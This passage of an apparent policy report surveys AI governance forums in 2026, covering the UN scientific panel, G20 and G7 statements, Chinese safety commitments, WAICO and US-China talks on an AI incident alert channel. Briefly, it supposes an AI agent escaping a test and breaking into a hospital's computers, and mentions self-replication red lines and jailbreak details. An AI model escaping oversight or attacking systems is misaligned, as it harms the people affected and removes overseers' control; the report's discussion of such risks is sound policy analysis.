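In February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the Panel's members, and the General Assembly approved them by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against them, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained and 72 countries did not vote. The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Two of the Panel's members nevertheless come from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

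The administration's objection goes beyond the Panel. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes the White House adviser Michael Kratsios as saying at the New Delhi summit later that month, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that bureaucracy and central control would keep AI from leading to a brighter future.

This misdescribes the Panel, which can neither regulate nor recommend regulations. American officials could reply that the UN's climate panel also began by assessing evidence, and that a treaty followed four years later. That worry would apply more to the "common understandings" due in 2027 than to a scientific report.

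Other governments had narrower concerns. Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian nominee helped manage a state-owned bank and had other links to Russian institutions. The United Kingdom voted for the Panel's members but urged them to publish their rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Clear rules on disagreement would be especially useful because experts differ widely on how dangerous advanced AI is.

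### The G20 at Chapel Hill

The United States has been more comfortable in the G20, where it held the presidency in 2026. Its Commerce Department and the White House science office hosted a ministers' meeting at Chapel Hill, North Carolina. In a statement agreed on 2 September, the ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing them to take part in international discussions.

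The statement contains the Carolina Principles, under which governments should fund research and remove obstacles to it, help new products reach the market through secure testing, and rely on existing sector rules where appropriate. New regulation should deal only with problems that existing rules cannot. The rest covers AI in public services, workers' skills, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. The word "safety" appears once, in a passage on comparing test data between trading partners, and the statement does not address catastrophic risk.

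Ministers endorsed "secure and trustworthy" AI and encouraged work on measurement science, but also affirmed that consumers would decide, through competition, which models best meet their needs. Competition can reward a reliable product, but it does much less for people harmed by a model they did not buy.

Phrases such as "where appropriate" and "consistent with applicable legal frameworks" helped make agreement possible. The EU can keep its AI Act, the US government can keep relying on voluntary commitments, and both can say they are following the statement, which limits what anyone can infer from the consensus.

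G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami from 14 December. The United Kingdom then takes over the presidency and plans to seek an agreement on AI during its term. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block a text that looked like global governance. An agreement on measurement would probably be the easiest to reach, because the Chapel Hill ministers have already encouraged that work and the United Kingdom coordinates the Network of national institutes. Shared limits on frontier models would be much harder to reconcile with the sentence on sovereignty.

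### How national institutes feed in

Governments bring national views to all these forums through their delegations, and some experts, such as Bengio, work in more than one. UK AISI helps run the secretariat of his safety report, so he had worked with a national institute for several years before joining the UN Panel. The resolution does not give the institutes seats of their own on the Panel.

The G7 digital ministers made a more direct connection in their declaration of 29 May 2026, which announced discussions that would include members of the Network and the OECD. The discussions aim to make different frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to understand and compare. The institutes and the OECD each have something the other needs. The institutes know why two tests of the same model can produce different scores, and the OECD has dozens of company reports that are hard to compare.

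These discussions were to begin under the French presidency, which ends this month, and the declaration sets no date for results. The United States holds the next presidency. It belongs to the Network and supported the declaration, so it has no obvious reason to drop the work but could give it a lower priority.

G7 leaders also discussed testing when they met in Evian, France, in June. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that they agreed to share data and work towards impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing models. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined one session. The United States had just blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models, and Euronews (2026) reported that allies realised they could lose access to American technology at short notice. Bitter found that the allies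 were pursuing both cooperation with the United States and independence from it.

### Are there too many forums?

The forums overlap. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that the Evian summit and the Geneva Dialogue fell within about six weeks of each other. The Network met in Seoul in the same month as the Dialogue. Bengio now leads two international scientific reports on AI. In 2027 the Global Dialogue and the Geneva AI summit will take place a month apart, while the United States chairs the G7 and the United Kingdom chairs the G20. A small country may have to choose between meetings or send someone who has had no time to read the papers, whereas a rich one can send different officials to each.

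Some of this overlap is useful. The OECD's questionnaire refers to the Seoul commitments on risk thresholds and to the New Delhi commitments on usage data and testing in different languages. A company can report on promises from three forums in one document, so readers know where to look. This gives the summits some of the follow-up they lack, though it does not make the promises stricter.

One argument for having several forums is that they can try different things. The OECD tested its questionnaire on a few dozen volunteers, found that the open-ended questions confused them, and revised it within about 15 months. A treaty with the same faults would have been much harder to amend. Separate forums also prevent any one government from blocking everything. The United States could not stop the UN from appointing its Panel, and the G7 could develop its code without China's consent.

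No single forum could easily combine the advantages of the G7, OECD, G20 and UN. The G7 can bring a few leaders and chief executives into one room, but it leaves out most of the world. The UN includes nearly every country, but 163 delegations could not discuss an unreleased model in confidence.

Critics worry about forum shopping, in which states and companies choose the least demanding forum. The American record fits this description fairly well. The administration opposed the UN Panel, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which emphasizes voluntary measures, and hosted a G20 meeting whose statement put national sovereignty near the start. The administration may simply believe that national governments should regulate technology. But the effect is similar, because it can cite the G20 as proof that it cooperates while rejecting the forum where most countries have a voice.

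Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, but neither accepted all of the EU's code or filed a Hiroshima report. By contrast, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Seoul commitments and the EU's code and filed reports in both Hiroshima rounds, though Anthropic's first report suggests that filing one can take little effort.

Forum shopping does the most damage when companies can substitute a weak promise for a strong one. The OECD tries to prevent this by warning that a Hiroshima report does not count as compliance with any other framework. A company that sells a frontier model in Europe must therefore still satisfy the AI Act, even if it has filed voluntary reports. Governments without such a law may be tempted to accept the report instead.

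## How does China take part?

China has its own company commitments and a counterpart to the safety institutes. In July 2026, it founded an international AI organisation with 28 other countries. But it is outside the Network, and only three Chinese companies joined the Seoul commitments. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about serious AI incidents, though they have published few details.

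### What Chinese companies promise

In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance of China released a set of safety commitments, which 17 Chinese companies endorsed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek. The alliance is an industry group, but a government research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), plays a leading part in it. The arrangement resembles the White House commitments of 2023 in that a government body brought companies together to sign one text.

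The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) covers safety teams, model testing, data protection, secure infrastructure, transparency and safety research. Most of these have an equivalent in the Seoul commitments.

| Subject | Chinese commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test models rigorously | Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
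| Openness | Be more transparent | Publish a safety framework by a set date and explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" |
| Security | Protect data and infrastructure | Protect the weights of unreleased models |
| Responsibility | Set up safety and risk management teams | Assign staff and money to the work |
| Thresholds | Not among the six subjects | Set limits on severe risk, and do not develop or deploy a model that exceeds them |

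AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that the Chinese text closely mirrors the Seoul one. The two do match on testing, security and staffing, but the Chinese text has no counterpart to the most demanding Seoul promise. A Chinese company could apparently test a model, find that it would help someone make a biological weapon, and release it anyway without breaking any of the six Chinese promises. The White House accord also lacks a counterpart to that Seoul promise.

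Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI were the only Chinese developers to join the Seoul commitments, so at most three companies signed both texts. At first, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign. The organisers had approached others before the summit, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, cautions that their absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. The British government's updated list of February 2025 added more Chinese companies, including MiniMax (MLex, 2025).

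Joining seems to have made little visible difference, since none of the three had published the promised safety framework by the end of 2025.

### The rules companies must follow

Chinese developers also face binding rules, which give the state more power over a product's release than UK AISI or CAISI has. Under measures issued in July 2023, anyone who offers the public a chatbot or an image generator must register it with the government. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* counts 302 registered systems by the end of 2024, 238 of them registered that year, and compares the process to licensing.

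Registration tests cover content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. A model could pass them and still be very good at hacking, so the voluntary commitments address risks that registration mostly doesn't. Chinese institutions also study the more extreme dangers. Concordia AI's database has more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations, and at least three government-backed research institutions have published tests for frontier risks, although publishing a test doesn't give an institution the power to stop a release based on the results.

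Technical standards may eventually connect the two systems. In the same month as the company commitments, the industry ministry set up a 41-member committee to write standards on subjects including AI testing and risk. Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba have representatives on it, according to MLex's *China's MIIT forms AI-standardization committee with industry leaders* (2024). The companies that promised rigorous testing can therefore help define it, much as American companies can through NIST's consortium.

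### The Chinese counterpart to the institutes

Several Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the Paris summit in February 2025. It presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. Its Chinese name translates more literally as a research network for AI development and safety, with development first. "Network" is the better description because CnAISDA links existing organisations, whereas UK AISI is a single government body with its own testers.

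The association has been useful mainly as a point of contact for foreign researchers who want to talk to Chinese colleagues about testing. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door discussion in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, covering evaluation, standards and cooperation (Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026)).

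It is less clear whether CnAISDA can speak for the government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight state bodies with an interest in AI safety, including the internet regulator, the security ministries and the army. It concludes that China still has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. It describes a similar problem in the United States, where several bodies are competing for the role.

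### Inside the summits, outside the Network

China has endorsed the main declarations of three of the four AI summits, all except Seoul's. The United States has also endorsed three, but not the Paris declaration. China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to the Paris summit as Xi Jinping's special envoy, although Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes the delegation as low-key.

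When the Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, China had not named an official institute that could have joined, as ChinaTalk's *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?* pointed out. This became a weaker explanation for China's absence three months later, when CnAISDA launched. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted the launch as a bid for a seat at the table. China still has not joined the Network, perhaps partly because CnAISDA's authority is uncertain. Politics probably matters more, since NIST describes countering "authoritarian influence" as one purpose of American participation.

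### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also set up its own forum. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

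Other founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). None of the founders named in these two reports belongs to the Network. The Network's members compare testing methods, while Xi presented WAICO as a response to the Global South and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. A government with no AI laboratory may well find the training more useful than a guide to evaluating frontier models.

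WAICO is outside the United Nations, although its founding agreement upholds the purposes of the UN Charter. António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023 (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). He added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. The same objection could apply to a body hosted by one of the two leading AI powers, though WAICO already has 29 members, compared with the Network's ten.

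As of December 2026, WAICO has a founding agreement and a headquarters city, but little is publicly known about its work since the launch. No published test, standard or company commitment yet supports its promise of safety, so it is too early to treat WAICO as a rival to the Network except in membership.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration began talks with China on AI risk in earnest in September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges, which took place during trade consultations, as candid and constructive. China's commerce ministry called this the two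 sides' first dialogue on AI, although officials had met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The ministry's description suggests that there were no formal talks on AI in 2025.

Within a week, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical. The American government calls the subject "super intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government calls it AI and promises the exchange "in November".

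The channel is meant to prevent a government from mistaking an AI accident for a deliberate attack by another state. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese investigators would see an attack from the United States and could reasonably suspect the American government. With a prompt warning, they would know what had happened and perhaps how to stop it. The summer's hacking incidents make such a case plausible.

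A warning system needs rules about when to use it. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed what the November talks should settle: which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control, how quickly each side must report such behaviour, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't. By 17 November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). California's SB 53, by comparison, sets fixed deadlines for companies to report incidents.

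Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This would make the talks similar to the Network's work. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments gave different accounts of the result. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but mentions no military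 agreement. The leaders may have agreed on more than Beijing published, or Bessent may have made a general remark sound more specific. Without a joint text, neither government can easily hold the other to any such agreement.

It is also unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. A caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as scheduled for that month. The governments may count the Shenzhen meeting as that dialogue. Abiri thought the talks should move beyond warnings about accidents and next address what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

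### Scientists' dialogues

Scientists reached more specific agreements well before their governments did. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings that began in 2023, bring together Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Chinese researchers such as Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for developers to have outsiders evaluate powerful models before deployment.

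These statements are not binding, since the participants cannot sign for a government or a company, but they show that experts from both countries can agree on the worst dangers. Two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers at the Seoul summit named some of the same dangers in their statement on severe risks, which China did not join. This overlap makes it harder to attribute China's absence to a basic disagreement about the science, though it doesn't prove that the scientists influenced the ministers.

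Unofficial contacts have continued alongside the official talks. In October 2026 the Brookings Institution in Washington held a discussion of practical steps for the two governments (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). Yuyuan Tantian spoke to people involved in such contacts and found them more optimistic than a few months earlier. One of them, California state senator Jerry McNerney, suggested that his state could build trust with China first if the federal government moved slowly.

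### Should the other forums include China?

Companies make joint promises so that each can delay a model with some assurance that its rivals will too, and some of those rivals are Chinese. American companies could all agree to wait and still worry about DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the shortage of Chinese signatories substantially limited the Seoul commitments for this reason. Leaving Chinese developers out also gives everyone else an excuse to weaken their promises.

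Chinese models also reach other countries whether or not those countries' governments cooperate with Beijing. UK AISI and CAISI could test Moonshot's Kimi K3 without China's help, but Moonshot had not agreed to wait for their results before releasing the model for download.

Opponents worry that cooperation would give away security knowledge. A good test of hacking ability contains realistic attack tasks and the prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance. Someone could use these to train a model to attack better. Details of a new jailbreak, or of how a company protects its weights, would be even more useful to a hostile government. Bessent has said that attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. A government that believes this will not want to explain its best tests to Beijing. China has reasons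 for caution too, since one of CAISI's jobs is to look for backdoors in foreign AI systems.

This objection is persuasive for attack tasks and unpublished weaknesses, but much less so for incident warnings. To warn China about an escaped agent, the United States would need to share roughly when it escaped, which systems it reached and how to shut it out. General testing advice is not secret either, because the Network publishes its guide. Governments could therefore include China in some of this work while keeping the sensitive part among allies, as they already do in other areas of security.

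The other objection is that China would block agreement or insist on a weaker text. Its refusal to join the Seoul statement on risk thresholds lends this some support. But China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which is more explicit about catastrophic harm than any later summit's main declaration, and the United States rejected the Paris text. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the Shenzhen talks that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control. Xi's call was easy to make and is not evidence that Beijing would accept foreign inspection of its models. Still, this record suggests that leaving China out would not necessarily make strict rules easier to agree on.

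Even if the US and Chinese governments wanted to share testing methods, they would have to decide who should do it. The Treasury has led the US side so far, mostly alongside trade talks, but its officials do not test models. CAISI tests models, but it has no clear counterpart in Beijing with the authority to make an agreement and ensure that Chinese companies follow it.
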